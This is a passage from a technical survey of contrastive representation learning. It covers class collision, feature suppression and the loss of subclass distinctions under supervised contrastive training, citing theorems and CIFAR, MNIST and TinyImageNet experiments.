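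Under this assumption, a low contrastive loss guarantees good classification. Take one negative per anchor, and scale the loss $L$ so that it equals 1 when the positive and the negative are equally similar to the anchor. Let $p$ be the probability that the negative comes from the anchor's class. A classifier that compares an example with the means of two classes then has an average loss of at most

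$$\frac{L-p}{1-p}$$

The proof replaces the positive and the negative with their class means, which cannot raise the loss, by Jensen's inequality. If the classes differ, the resulting loss is that of the classifier. If the classes are the same, the two means cancel and the loss is 1 for any encoder.

Arora and colleagues call the second case class collision. The loss in this case is at least 1, and can be higher if the class is spread out. In one of their examples, the encoder must either map every image to zero, which is useless, or separate two classes perfectly while spreading each one widely. Mapping every image to zero gives the lower contrastive loss. In their bound for several negatives, the penalty for spread grows with the number of negatives, so adding more can do harm.

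A test of the theory on CIFAR-100 drew positives from the same labelled category. A linear classifier on the embeddings told two random categories apart with 93.2% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 36.9% when it had to choose among all 100. Adding more negatives stopped helping beyond a certain number.

The theorem assumes that hidden classes exist, so it cannot be used to predict how narrow they are. In practice, positives are usually two crops of one photograph, which share the breed, the individual dog and the lawn behind it, much more than two independently chosen dogs would share. *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (2024) therefore argues that the assumption is still plausible if the hidden classes are narrow, such as a specific type of car. In the extreme case, every photograph is its own hidden class, and the theorem guarantees nothing about breeds.

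Chuang, Robinson and colleagues (2020), in *Debiased Contrastive Learning*, try to remove the effect of class collision. In a test where labels were available, they found that drawing negatives only from other classes improved performance. They then designed a correction that needs no labels. *Sample-Specific Debiasing for Better Image-Text Models* (2023) sets out the identity behind it. If a share ρ of the data belongs to the anchor's class, the data as a whole are a mixture of that class and everything else. The average exponential over true negatives is then

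$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{other}}\left[e^{s/\tau}\right] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{all}}\left[e^{s/\tau}\right]-\rho\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{same}}\left[e^{s/\tau}\right]}{1-\rho}$$

where $s$ is the similarity to the anchor. Random images provide an estimate of the first average on the right, and altered copies of the anchor stand in for the rest of its class in the second.

In the first section's example at τ = 0.5, the exponential was 3.32 for the terrier and 0.67 for the cat. If half the data are dogs like the terrier and half are cats like the cat, the average exponential is 1.995. With ρ = 0.5, the formula gives (1.995 − 1.66)/0.5 = 0.67, the value for the cat alone, so the loss no longer pushes the spaniel away from the terrier.

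Chuang and colleagues report that the corrected loss consistently outperformed earlier methods on benchmarks in vision, language and reinforcement learning. However, the engineer has to choose ρ, and the right value depends on how fine the categories are. One half suits two equally common species, while one quarter suits four equally common breeds. The smaller value is better for telling spaniels from terriers, because the larger one removes more of the push between them.

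### A bound on the effect of same-class negatives

Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning*, ask how much these mistaken negatives matter. They compare the self-supervised loss with a label-aware version that deletes the anchor's own class from the negatives. In both versions, the only positives are altered copies of the anchor. For any encoder and $C$ classes of equal size, the self-supervised loss is at least as high as the label-aware loss and exceeds it by at most

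$$\log\left(1+\frac{e^2}{C-1}\right)$$

The proof compares the losses for one anchor. They differ only in their denominators, so the gap is $\log(1+S/O)$, where $S$ is the sum of the exponentiated cosine similarities between the anchor and the images in its class, and $O$ is the same sum over all other classes. Cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, so each term lies between $1/e$ and $e$. The other classes together have $C-1$ times as many images, so $S/O$ is at most $e^2/(C-1)$.

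For CIFAR-100, the bound is about 0.33 with the 20 broad classes and 0.07 with the 100 narrow ones. The formula has no temperature term, which is the same as setting τ = 1. At other temperatures, $e^2$ becomes $e^{2/\tau}$, and the bound grows quickly as τ falls.

Luthra and colleagues also find the minimum of the label-aware loss, again treating embeddings as free points. When the classes are the same size and there are at least $C-1$ dimensions, each class collapses to a single point and these points form a simplex, exactly as under the supervised loss. The loss has no term that pulls two different dogs together or keeps them apart, but it pushes every dog away from the cats in the same direction, so all the dogs end up at the same point.

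The self-supervised loss has a very different minimum, where all images are equally far apart. The last column of the table shows how much that loss increases when 50,000 images, the size of the CIFAR-100 training set, move from equal spacing to full collapse.

| Classes | τ | Upper bound on the gap | Increase in self-supervised loss from full collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.037 |
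| 100 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.007 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 1.35 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.043 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 17.1 | 7.0 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 15.4 | 5.4 |

At τ = 1, the self-supervised loss is almost the same whether all the images are separated or each of the 100 classes is merged into a point. At τ = 0.1, which worked best in the SimCLR experiments, merging each class gives a much higher loss, and the bound is too loose to be informative.

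### Groups that are loose but separable

Luthra and colleagues found that the self-supervised network formed recognisable groups, but looser ones than a network trained with the label-aware loss. They trained a linear probe on each network's embeddings, using 100 labelled images per category. With the self-supervised embeddings, the probe's accuracy was 86.3% on CIFAR-10, 61.7% on CIFAR-100 and 72.9% on mini-ImageNet, a 100-category subset of ImageNet. With the label-aware embeddings, it was 95.6%, 73.7% and 81.3%.

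To explain why loose groups can still be easy to classify, they measure variation along the line between two class centres. For classes $i$ and $j$ with means $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$, let $u_{ij}$ be the vector of length one that points from one mean to the other. The directional measure is

$$\tilde V_{ij} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\left[(z-\mu_i)\cdot u_{ij}\right]}{\lVert\mu_i-\mu_j\rVert^2}$$

where $z$ is the embedding of a random member of class $i$. The ordinary measure $V_{ij}$ divides the whole within-class variance by the same squared distance. For two classes and $m$ labelled examples of each, with $m$ at least 10, they prove that a classifier based on the nearest class mean has an expected error of at most

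$$14\,\tilde V + \frac{28.5}{m}\,V$$

with both measures averaged over the two classes.

In the earlier example of breed and pose, the spaniel and terrier centres are 0.1 apart. If half the dogs of each breed are sitting, pose adds a variance of 0.04 within each breed. The ordinary measure is therefore 4, which indicates two badly mixed groups, but the directional measure is zero because pose varies at right angles to the line between the centres. With 1,000 labelled dogs per breed, the bound on the error is about 11%.

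Self-supervised training lowered the ordinary measure only modestly but cut the directional one by about a factor of ten. The bound is less precise than this pattern. Even with better constants, 500 labelled examples of each of two categories guarantee only an error below 45%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Two losses can have similar values and still produce different embeddings. To test for this, Luthra, Mishra and Galanti (2025), in *On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, trained pairs of networks with different losses but the same starting weights, batches and augmentations. They compared the pairwise similarities in each network using CKA, a score that is 1 when the two patterns match. After 1,000 passes through Tiny-ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet, CKA was 0.87 between the self-supervised and label-aware networks, but only 0.043 between the self-supervised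 network and one trained with the ordinary supervised loss.

The label-aware and supervised losses have the same minimum, so the two scores would be equal if both networks had reached it. At least one network was still far from the minimum, so the theorem about the minimum does not describe both networks at that stage. The self-supervised and label-aware networks matched more closely with more classes and higher temperatures, as the bound suggests, and less closely when training continued much longer.

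### The same bound for random groups

The gap bound depends only on the number and sizes of the classes. If the 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images were sorted at random into 100 groups of 500, the gap would still be at most 0.07 at τ = 1. Merging each random group into a point would also raise the self-supervised loss by the same 0.007. Luthra and colleagues point out that their result holds for all such labellings at once, so it can't explain why a network groups bicycles together instead of 500 random photographs.

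The comparison between 20 and 100 classes has the same limitation. The bound is tighter for the narrow categories because deleting a smaller class removes fewer negatives, so the comparison does not show that narrow categories form more easily than broad ones.

Overlap between augmentations may explain why groups form without labels. HaoChen, Wei and colleagues developed this theory in 2021, and *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (Saunshi, Ash and colleagues, 2022) summarises it. The theory treats every possible altered image as a point and links two points if they could come from the same photograph. For example, a tight crop of brown fur might come from either of two spaniels, so it connects them. If links are dense within a category and rare between categories, an embedding with a low enough loss lets a linear classifier separate the categories.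 This would also explain finer groups such as breeds, since spaniels might have more links to each other than to terriers.

Saunshi and colleagues doubt that real augmentations overlap enough. They took 5,000 CIFAR-10 images from a single category and trained a network to identify which image an altered copy came from. It was more than 99.5% accurate on new copies. The 2021 guarantee contains the term α/λ, where α is the error in predicting the category from an altered image and λ measures how densely the links connect the images. Saunshi and colleagues prove that when the embedding has few dimensions compared with the number of images, λ is at most about twice the error in identifying the original. With an identification error of 0.5%, λ is at most about 0.01, so α/λ is at least about 100 times α.

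Without any overlap, the loss cannot favour meaningful groups, because swapping the embeddings of photographs, along with those of their altered copies, leaves it unchanged. Saunshi and colleagues prove that any encoder's embeddings can be rearranged in this way so that the loss is no higher but a linear classifier performs close to chance on a balanced two-way task. Like the proofs about supervised training, this result requires an encoder that can produce any arrangement.

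### How network design affects the groups

Real encoders produce some arrangements more easily than others. Saunshi and colleagues demonstrate this on artificial inputs made of many coordinates, each +1 or −1. The category depends on the first few coordinates. Augmentation leaves those unchanged and multiplies all the others by a random number between 0 and 1.

| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Accuracy on the category |
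|---|---|---|
| Constructed to be useful | 4.939 | 100% |
| Constructed to be useless | 4.939 | 50% |
| Small neural network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Same network with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear | 5.134 | 99.5% |

Shrinking a coordinate does not change its sign, so a flexible encoder can still identify the original input from coordinates unrelated to the category. A linear encoder can't compute the sign and does better by relying on the coordinates that augmentation leaves unchanged, so it has the highest loss in the table and the best accuracy of the trained encoders.

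The same thing happened with photographs. Saunshi and colleagues added a few pseudorandom pixels to each CIFAR-10 image so that any altered copy could be matched to its original. The Vision Transformer and the MLP-Mixer, which have few built-in assumptions about images, reached a much lower contrastive loss than a ResNet, but their accuracy fell almost to chance. The ResNet ignored the added pixels and classified the images well. On news articles, an encoder that only counts words reached about 90% accuracy under each of four kinds of augmentation, while a Transformer could lower its loss and still classify articles poorly.

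HaoChen and Ma (2022), in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, prove a similar result, that an encoder with limited capacity recovers the clusters that suit its design and ignores many others in the data. Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026), in *The Loss Is Not Enough*, compared three designs of about the same size on CIFAR-10. A ResNet beat a Vision Transformer, which beat a plain network that receives the image as one long list of numbers. The ResNet's lead over the plain network grew when they removed random cropping from the augmentations, so design mattered more when the augmentations provided less guidance.

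These experiments measure whether useful categories appear, mostly broad ones such as the ten in CIFAR-10. They suggest that augmentations and encoder design both affect which categories form, but they do not show how to predict whether a particular encoder will separate two breeds.

### Feature suppression

An encoder may also miss a category because it can already distinguish the images using an easier feature, which is called feature suppression. The added pixels are an extreme case. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (Xue, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) analyses when feature suppression happens.

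The theorem covers a linear encoder with $p$ outputs, trained with a squared version of the contrastive loss. Each artificial example has a class feature (such as dog or cat), a subclass feature (fluffy or not fluffy) and one of several irrelevant features (a grass or forest background), plus noise. The theorem ranks the features by variance. For the class and subclass features, the variance is the square of the feature's strength. The other $K-2$ of the $K$ features are irrelevant, and each appears in one example out of $K-2$, so its variance is its squared strength divided by $K-2$. The ranking also includes the number 1, which stands for a constant output that every example shares.

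If $p$ is at most $K$ and the class variance is not among the $p$ largest numbers, some encoders that minimize the loss still represent the class, but the one with the smallest weights gives the class zero weight.

Suppose the class (species) has a variance of 0.5, the subclass (fluffiness) has a variance of 0.3, and two kinds of background have variances of 0.8 and 0.6. With three outputs, the smallest-weight solution keeps the constant and the two backgrounds but loses the species and the fluffiness. With four outputs it also keeps the species, and with five it keeps the fluffiness too. Gradient training on the artificial data agreed with the theorem: the class feature faded once the variance of an irrelevant feature exceeded its own. For deep networks, the preference for small weights is a plausible explanation that Xue and colleagues have not proved.

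A second theorem covers the case where there are so many possible irrelevant features that almost every image has its own, and the augmentations disturb the class feature but leave the irrelevant ones intact. The smallest-weight solution then ignores the class, however many outputs there are. Xue and colleagues relate this result to earlier tests with handwritten digits placed over colourful photographs, in which the background suppressed the digits, especially when the augmentations left colours unchanged.

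One controlled test used images with a random number stored in an extra channel alongside red, green and blue. All altered copies of an image share its number. Two random bits give four possible numbers, so the encoder can rule out about three quarters of the negatives from the number alone. Fifteen bits give 32,768, so in a batch of 512 images the anchor would rarely share its number with any other image. The encoder could then come close to the lowest loss without using the picture. On handwritten digits, more bits made suppression worse, and a larger embedding helped except in the 15-bit case.

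On CIFAR-10 with two random bits, Xue and colleagues treated vehicles and animals as the classes and the ten original categories as the subclasses. They varied the width of a ResNet, which sets the number of filters in every layer. As the width rose from 4 to 128, subclass accuracy rose from 34.38% to 76.69%, and class accuracy rose from 86.73% to 97.65%. The small network therefore lost much more accuracy on subclasses than on classes. On CIFAR-100 with one random bit, subclass accuracy rose from 11.67% to 38.51%.

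Widening a network makes all of it more capable, so not all of this gain comes from the larger embedding. Xue and colleagues also widened only the last block of the narrowest network by a factor of 16, which gave it an embedding of 512 numbers, the same size as in the network of width 64. Its subclass accuracy on the altered CIFAR-10 was 58.12%, compared with 71.96% for the network of width 64. By this comparison, the wider last block accounts for a little under two thirds of the gain between widths 4 and 64, and the wider lower layers account for the rest.

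### When augmentations erase a fine distinction

Random colour changes stop the encoder from relying on a colourful background, but they can also remove a colour difference that someone needs. Two species of finch, for example, might look the same except that one has a red breast and the other a yellow one. In their mini-ImageNet experiments, Luthra, Yang and Galanti used a hue setting of 0.2, which in common software allows shifts of up to 72 degrees around the colour circle in either direction. Red and yellow are 60 degrees apart, so an altered red finch can look exactly like a yellow one. An encoder must give identical images identical embeddings, so the loss then pulls both species toward the same point.

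The same augmentations turn each copy grey with a probability of 0.2, so exactly one copy is grey in 32% of positive pairs. An encoder that responds strongly to colour would place the copies in those pairs apart, which would raise its loss. This applies even to colours too far apart for the hue shifts to make them overlap, such as red and blue-green. In the theory of HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, these colour changes add links between the two species, which makes them harder to separate.

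Zaliaduonis and colleagues prove a more general result about features that augmentations vary. They split the true description of an image into a part $u$ that positive pairs always share, such as the finch's shape, and a part $v$ that differs between them, such as its colour. With many negatives, and under idealised assumptions about how the images are distributed, an encoder that preserves all distances does not have the lowest loss. A better one is

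$$h(u,v)=\frac{(u,\lambda v)}{\lVert(u,\lambda v)\rVert}$$

with λ slightly below 1. Shrinking colour brings positive pairs closer together, and for a small change this gain outweighs the loss of uniformity.

The theorem shows that some shrinkage helps, but not how much occurs in a trained network. If colour doesn't shrink all the way to zero, the representation still encodes it, but less strongly, and a linear probe could still separate the two finches.

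## Training runs in which subclasses are learned and then lost

At the loss minimum that Graf and colleagues found, every dog image in the training set maps to a single point. Their theorem does not determine where the encoder places dogs it was not trained on, so new spaniels and new terriers could still land in different places. The bound by Chen and colleagues covers new images, but for a flexible encoder it applies only under their strict definition of error.

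### Collapse on training images and on new images

*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) distinguishes two ways new images could collapse. In the strong version, every new image lands on the point of its correct class, which is unrealistic because a network trained on only ten images would then classify new ones as well as any classifier could. In the weak version, every new image lands on one of the class points, but possibly the wrong one.

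ResNet, DenseNet and VGG networks were trained with cross-entropy on five image datasets until the training loss was close to zero. Within-class variance became very small on the training images in most cases, but it never became negligible on the test images. As the CIFAR-10 training set grew from 12,500 to 50,000 images, the variance at the end of training fell on the test images but rose on the training images.

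Collapse on new images would be the more serious problem for subclasses. Hui and colleagues point out that if ten equally common categories were merged into two classes of five, and new images also collapsed, no classifier could identify the original ten with more than 20% accuracy, because it would have to guess among the five in each class.

### Solutions that keep the subclass and solutions that lose it

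In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, Xue and colleagues ask when supervised training causes collapse on new data. They use the same artificial dogs and cats as in their work on feature suppression, but now with class labels. Each input is

$$x = y\,\phi_1 v_1 + (s\,\phi_2 + \mu)\,v_2 + \rho\,\phi_k v_k + \xi$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and $s$ is 1 for a fluffy animal and −1 for a non-fluffy one. The vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the orthogonal class and subclass directions, with strengths $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$. The average value of the fluffiness coordinate is μ. The third term is the background, and the last term, ξ, is noise of strength σ along one randomly chosen direction. Altered copies of an input differ only in their noise, and the labels give only $y$.

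The encoder is linear, with a constant term and at least three outputs. The loss is a squared version of the supervised contrastive loss, known as the spectral loss:

$$L = -2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{same class}}\left[f(x)\cdot f(x^+)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{all pairs}}\left[\left(f(x)\cdot f(x')\right)^2\right]$$

Apart from a constant, this loss is the average squared difference between the dot product of two embeddings and a target. The target is 2 for two animals of the same class and 0 for a dog and a cat. An encoder that meets every target maps all the training dogs to one point and all the training cats to another, at right angles to the first. A linear encoder can do this if the inputs have far more dimensions than there are training copies.

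Xue and colleagues prove that some encoders with the lowest possible loss still separate the subclasses on new data. This is possible because, with so many dimensions, almost every training copy has noise in a direction of its own. Suppose $\phi_2 = 1$ and $\mu = 0$, so that the fluffiness coordinate is 1 for fluffy dogs and −1 for the others. One output of the encoder can equal this coordinate, minus the noise coordinate of each fluffy training copy divided by σ, plus the noise coordinate of each non-fluffy copy divided by σ. The output is then zero for every training copy, so it has no effect on the loss. A new image almost always has noise in an unused direction, so the noise terms are zero and the output is 1 or −1. A linear classifier can therefore tell new fluffy dogs from the others almost perfectly, even though the encoder maps all the training dogs to the same point.

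This solution needs large weights. With 5,000 training copies and σ = 1, the weight vector for that output has a length of about 71, compared with 1 for an output that uses the fluffiness coordinate alone. The extra output does not reduce the loss, so among the lowest-loss encoders, the one with the smallest weights omits it. Xue and colleagues prove that when μ = 0, this encoder gives fluffiness no weight, so a linear classifier on its embeddings can only guess the subclass of a new animal. When μ is not zero, some weight can remain, but it is at most proportional to $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of training copies, so it shrinks as $N$ grows.

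### Why gradient descent learns the subclass early

Both results describe solutions without showing which one training reaches. Xue and colleagues therefore follow gradient descent from small random weights. The squared term in the loss is negligible at first, so only the pull between animals of the same class matters. That pull depends only on the class centres, which are the average dog and the average cat. If the constant term counts as an extra input equal to 1, the average dog has coordinates $(1, \phi_1, \mu)$ for constant, class and fluffiness, and the average cat has $(1, -\phi_1, \mu)$. The backgrounds and most of the noise average out.

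The covariance matrix of the class centres, calculated here without subtracting the overall mean, describes how strongly the centres extend in each direction. Early in training, weights that point along an eigenvector of this matrix grow without changing direction, at a speed set by its eigenvalue. The eigenvector $(1, 0, \mu)$ represents the features dogs and cats share and has eigenvalue $1+\mu^2$, while $(0, 1, 0)$ represents the feature that separates them and has eigenvalue $\phi_1^2$. If $1+\mu^2$ is larger than $\phi_1^2$, the shared direction is learned first, and it includes fluffiness whenever $\mu$ is not zero.

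Early in training, each step with learning rate η multiplies the weight along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $a$ by about $1+4\eta a$. For μ = $\phi_1$ = 1 and η = 0.05, this factor is 1.4 for the common direction and 1.2 for the class direction. After 20 steps, the weight along the common direction has grown about 840-fold and the weight along the class direction about 38-fold.

According to the theorem, under this condition and with small starting weights and little noise, a linear classifier can identify the subclass of new examples almost perfectly at some point early in training. The encoder learns fluffiness as part of what all the animals share, not because it helps to separate dogs from cats, which are equally fluffy on average. But a linear encoder that gives weight to average fluffiness also responds to differences in fluffiness, so the subclasses separate as a by-product. The theorem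 does not apply if μ = 0.

### The rise and fall in two experiments

In a simulation, Xue and colleagues trained a linear encoder with three outputs, so that a plot could show the whole embedding space. They used 1,000 artificial animals with five altered copies each, and plotted new examples. At epoch 45 (the 45th pass through the training data), the fluffy dogs, non-fluffy dogs, fluffy cats and non-fluffy cats formed four well-separated groups. The two dog groups then merged, as did the two cat groups. The weight on the class direction stayed high, while the weight on the subclass direction rose and then fell.

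The second experiment used photographs and the standard supervised contrastive loss of Khosla and colleagues. A ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-100 with the 20 broad labels. A linear probe tested how well its embeddings of new images could be sorted into the 100 narrow categories. Average subclass accuracy rose for about 200 epochs and then dropped to a low level, while accuracy on the broad classes never fell. Accuracy on a few subclasses, such as roads and rockets, reached about 80% before it declined.

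Even after subclass accuracy fell, the collapse on new images seems to have been incomplete. In a comparison on the same dataset, a network trained with the supervised loss for 1,000 epochs reached 26.11% accuracy on the subclasses. Each broad class contains five subclasses, so by Hui and colleagues' argument, embeddings that captured only the broad class would allow at most 20%.

### What causes the fall

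Xue and colleagues conjecture that the fall results from simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient descent to find simple solutions, such as those with small weights. They have proved that the smallest-weight solution loses the subclass and that gradient descent can learn the subclass early, but not that gradient descent later unlearns it, which they describe as the main open step. Researchers also disagree about what kind of simplicity gradient descent favours in problems of this form, with some evidence for small weights and some for low rank, which means using few independent directions.

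A simple argument supports the conjecture for the linear encoder. Every gradient step changes the weights by a combination of training inputs, so training cannot add weight along a direction at right angles to all of them. The combination of fluffiness and noise that preserves the subclass is such a direction. A linear encoder that starts near zero and reaches the lowest loss must therefore end close to the smallest-weight solution. The argument does not apply to a ResNet, because its output is not a linear function of the image.

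The simulation doesn't test the conjecture, because the loss alone can explain the simulation's result. The simulation used 5,000 training copies in 2,000 dimensions, whereas the theorems assume far more dimensions than the square of the number of copies. Many copies therefore had to share noise directions, so the encoder couldn't cancel fluffiness separately for each copy. In that case, every lowest-loss solution gives fluffiness almost no weight, whether or not training favours small weights.

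The gradient has two parts that may explain how this happens. One pulls the weights toward the class centres, and the other, which comes from the squared term, pushes back according to the variation among all the training examples. In the simulation, the pull was much larger at the start, and the weight on fluffiness peaked almost exactly when the two became equal. Fluffiness varies more among individual animals than between the class centres, so the push then outweighs the pull. The constant term can represent what dogs and cats share without varying from one dog to the next, and it replaces fluffiness. Xue and colleagues offer this account as a possible route to a proof.

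Xue and colleagues proved in 2024 that gradient training can erase a subclass distinction from the projection head's output. This happens because any response to the subclass in that output raises the loss, not because training settles on one of several equally good solutions. The weights on the subclass therefore shrink from the first step. Since they never rise first, the proof does not explain why the ResNet learns subclasses and then loses them.

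*A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* raises a different objection, that the 2023 analysis depends on the spectral loss, which is "rarely used in practice". This objection applies to the theorems but not to the CIFAR-100 run, which used the standard loss. The paper's alternative treats embeddings as points that can be placed freely, so it doesn't cover the course of training or new images.

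### Fine structure that lasts

Ordinary classifiers can also form subclass groups early, but they do not always lose them. When Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 categories merged in pairs, images of the same original category drew together first, and the two categories under each merged label drew together later. When they instead split each category randomly into two labels, the network again followed the real categories first, forming ten groups and only later moving toward twenty.

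The 2025 paper *Hypernym Bias* describes a different order, in which classifiers group labels into broad categories first, then narrower ones, and neural collapse comes last. It studies categories that the labels name, whereas merged labels don't name the original categories, so any grouping by them has to come from the images and the network.

In the merged-label experiment, the original categories were still visible as separate clusters after 1,000 epochs, long after the network had stopped making errors on the training set. Yang and colleagues also analyze a network with one hidden layer, trained on four artificial clusters with two labels. They prove that after a set number of steps, two examples from one cluster are much closer together than two examples from different clusters with the same label. The proof applies only to that point in training, so it doesn't rule out a later merger.

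These results differ from the CIFAR-100 run in both the loss and the categories. The categories seem to matter a great deal. When Yang and colleagues merged the CIFAR-100 categories at random into 20 classes, the network separated the original categories much better than it did under the official broad labels, which group similar things. The loss seems to matter less, at least on the official labels. In the 2024 experiments by Xue and colleagues, an ordinary classifier trained on those labels scored 33.7% on the narrow categories before the projection head, about two points below the supervised contrastive network, and 29.7% after it, about four points above. The comparison is approximate because the two networks also differed in batch size, weight decay and length of training.

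### Early stopping

If subclass accuracy peaks at around epoch 200, an engineer could stop training at that point. In the CIFAR-100 run, this would have meant somewhat lower accuracy on the broad classes, which was still rising. The peak is also hard to detect, because it doesn't show up in accuracy on the broad classes. Finding it requires subclass labels for at least some images, which the engineer could also use in training.

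Hui and colleagues ran the closest test of early stopping, using cross-entropy. They trained one network to tell odd from even handwritten digits and another to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, saving copies at different stages. They then trained each copy further on the individual digits or on eight of the original categories. Copies with lower within-class variance on the first task reached lower accuracy on the second, which favours stopping before the classes become very compact. However, the further training changed the whole network, so the test measured how good a starting point each copy was, not how much subclass information its embeddings already held.

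Xue and colleagues trained self-supervised networks on CIFAR-10 photographs with handwritten digits placed on top, then tested how well the digits could be identified from the embeddings. Early stopping improved the embeddings after the projection head when both altered copies of a photograph always kept the digit. It did not help when one copy lost its digit 20% of the time, even though training then works against the digit and stopping early might seem most useful.

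Adding a self-supervised term to the loss doesn't depend on stopping training at the right time. For the artificial animals, Xue and colleagues prove that the smallest-weight solution of this combined loss keeps both class and subclass if the subclass feature is strong enough compared with the backgrounds. On CIFAR-100, giving the self-supervised loss 20% of the weight raised subclass accuracy from 26.11% to 41.37%.

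## Image experiments that train on broad labels and test on narrow ones

The CIFAR-100 comparison at the end of the last section used a test called coarse-to-fine transfer. Researchers train a network on broad labels, freeze it, and train a linear probe to predict narrow labels from its embeddings. Hui and colleagues argue that a network that kept only the broad label could still score 20% if every broad class had five equally common subclasses.

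### Supervised and self-supervised losses compared

In *Perfectly Balanced*, Chen and colleagues ran this test on five datasets. They divided CIFAR-10 into animals and vehicles, and MNIST's handwritten digits into those below five and the rest. CIFAR-100 comes with 20 broad classes. They grouped TinyImageNet's 200 categories into 67 broad classes using ImageNet's hierarchy. They also made a version of CIFAR-100 with unequal subclasses, in which one subclass of each broad class keeps 500 training images and the others have 250, 100, 50 and 50. The table gives the accuracy on the narrow categories, in percent.

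| Dataset | Broad classes | Narrow classes | Cross-entropy alone | With supervised contrastive loss | With self-supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 10 | 71.1 | 51.8 | 77.6 |
| MNIST | 2 | 10 | 98.7 | 95.4 | 98.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 100 | 54.2 | 56.1 | 60.5 |
| CIFAR-100, unequal subclasses | 20 | 100 | 56.4 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| TinyImageNet | 67 | 200 | 44.4 | 43.9 | 44.9 |

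The self-supervised loss did better than the supervised one on every dataset. However, Chen and colleagues trained every network, a small Vision Transformer, with a cross-entropy loss on the broad labels as well as a contrastive loss. The networks in the last column therefore also learned from the labels, even though their contrastive loss ignored them.

Compared with cross-entropy training, the supervised contrastive loss lowered subclass accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 19 points, while the self-supervised loss raised it by 6.5. On CIFAR-100 both losses raised it, so supervised contrastive training does not always reduce subclass information relative to cross-entropy. Even the lowest accuracy, 51.8%, is far above the 20% possible from the broad label alone, so the subclasses had not fully merged on new images.

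The problem is hard to detect from accuracy on the broad labels. On the two CIFAR-10 classes, the supervised network scored 96.5% and the self-supervised one 97.7%, while their accuracies on the subclasses differed by almost 26 points.

### Does having few broad classes make the loss worse?

Chen and colleagues attribute the differences between datasets to the number of broad classes, arguing that class collapse is easier to achieve with fewer classes. The gap between the two losses is 25.8 points on CIFAR-10 (two broad classes), 4.4 points on CIFAR-100 (20) and 1.0 point on TinyImageNet (67).

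MNIST also has two broad classes, but its gap is only 3.0 points, partly because digits are easy to recognise. The supervised network's error rate was still nearly three times as high, at 4.6% against 1.6%. But it identified more than 95% of the digits, perhaps because of how they were divided. The digits below five have no shape in common, so a network can hardly separate them from the rest without recognising each one, whereas it can tell animals from vehicles without distinguishing cats from deer. Consistent with this, Yang and colleagues found that CIFAR-100 categories stayed easier to separate when merged at random than when merged into the official groups of similar things.

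Chen and colleagues' explanation is about how close training gets to full collapse, which is the minimum of the supervised loss for any number of classes. Two classes may bring a network closer to collapse because it needs few features to tell them apart, while 20 classes require many features, some of which also separate subclasses. This is compatible with the theoretical threshold for avoiding collapse being lower with two classes than with ten, because the threshold is the amount of self-supervised loss needed to move the minimum away from collapse. A low threshold would fit with how easily the CIFAR-10 result improved, since adding a self-supervised term to the supervised loss raised accuracy from 51.8% to 77.6%.

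The datasets differ in other ways that could produce the same trend. TinyImageNet has only three narrow categories per broad class on average, so guessing from the broad label alone would give 33.5% accuracy. The broad classes of CIFAR-100 group similar things, so the narrow categories are hard to tell apart under any loss. A cleaner test would divide the same images into two broad classes, then five, then twenty.

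An earlier version of the experiment also suggests caution about the smaller gaps. *The Details Matter* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a workshop paper from the same group, used the same kind of network on four of the five datasets. On CIFAR-10 the supervised loss was again far behind, at 52.5% against 71.7%. On the other two datasets with equal subclasses it was ahead, at 62.4% against 62.0% on CIFAR-100 and 98.8% against 97.1% on MNIST. The supervised result on CIFAR-100 differs by 6.3 points between the two papers, more than the 4.4-point gap between the losses in the later paper. Runs with different random seeds varied by only about 0.1 points on CIFAR-100 in the later paper, so some change in the set-up must have mattered much more than chance.

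### A spreading term and an autoencoder

Chen and colleagues propose a remedy that makes two additions to training with the supervised loss. The first is the within-class term from the section on proofs, which pushes members of the same class apart. The second is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short vector and then reconstructs the image from it. Reconstruction requires details that the broad label does not, such as the shape of a dog's ears. Unlike the methods in the next section, this remedy does not change the supervised loss's positives.

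In the theory, each class has its own autoencoder, which has to represent only the differences inside that class. Chen and colleagues instead used a single autoencoder in their experiments, trained with a reconstruction loss and cross-entropy on the broad labels. They trained it separately from the contrastive network and joined the vectors from the two networks before fitting the linear probe.

| Dataset | Supervised loss | Plus self-supervised term | Plus within-class term | Plus autoencoder | Plus within-class term and autoencoder |
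|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 51.8 | 77.6 | 77.1 | 71.7 | 79.1 |
| MNIST | 95.4 | 98.6 | 98.5 | 98.7 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.1 | 55.7 | 58.7 | 63.8 | 65.0 |
| CIFAR-100, unequal subclasses | 49.8 | 48.0 | 53.5 | 59.8 | 59.7 |
| TinyImageNet | 43.9 | 46.1 | 45.8 | 49.3 | 49.6 |

The full method beats the supervised loss by 11.1 points on average. The within-class term alone adds 7.3 points, mostly because of CIFAR-10. The full method beats the self-supervised loss by only 2.9 points on average, and has no lead without the autoencoder. On CIFAR-100, the self-supervised loss alone reached 60.5% on the subclasses, compared with 58.7% for the supervised loss with the within-class term.

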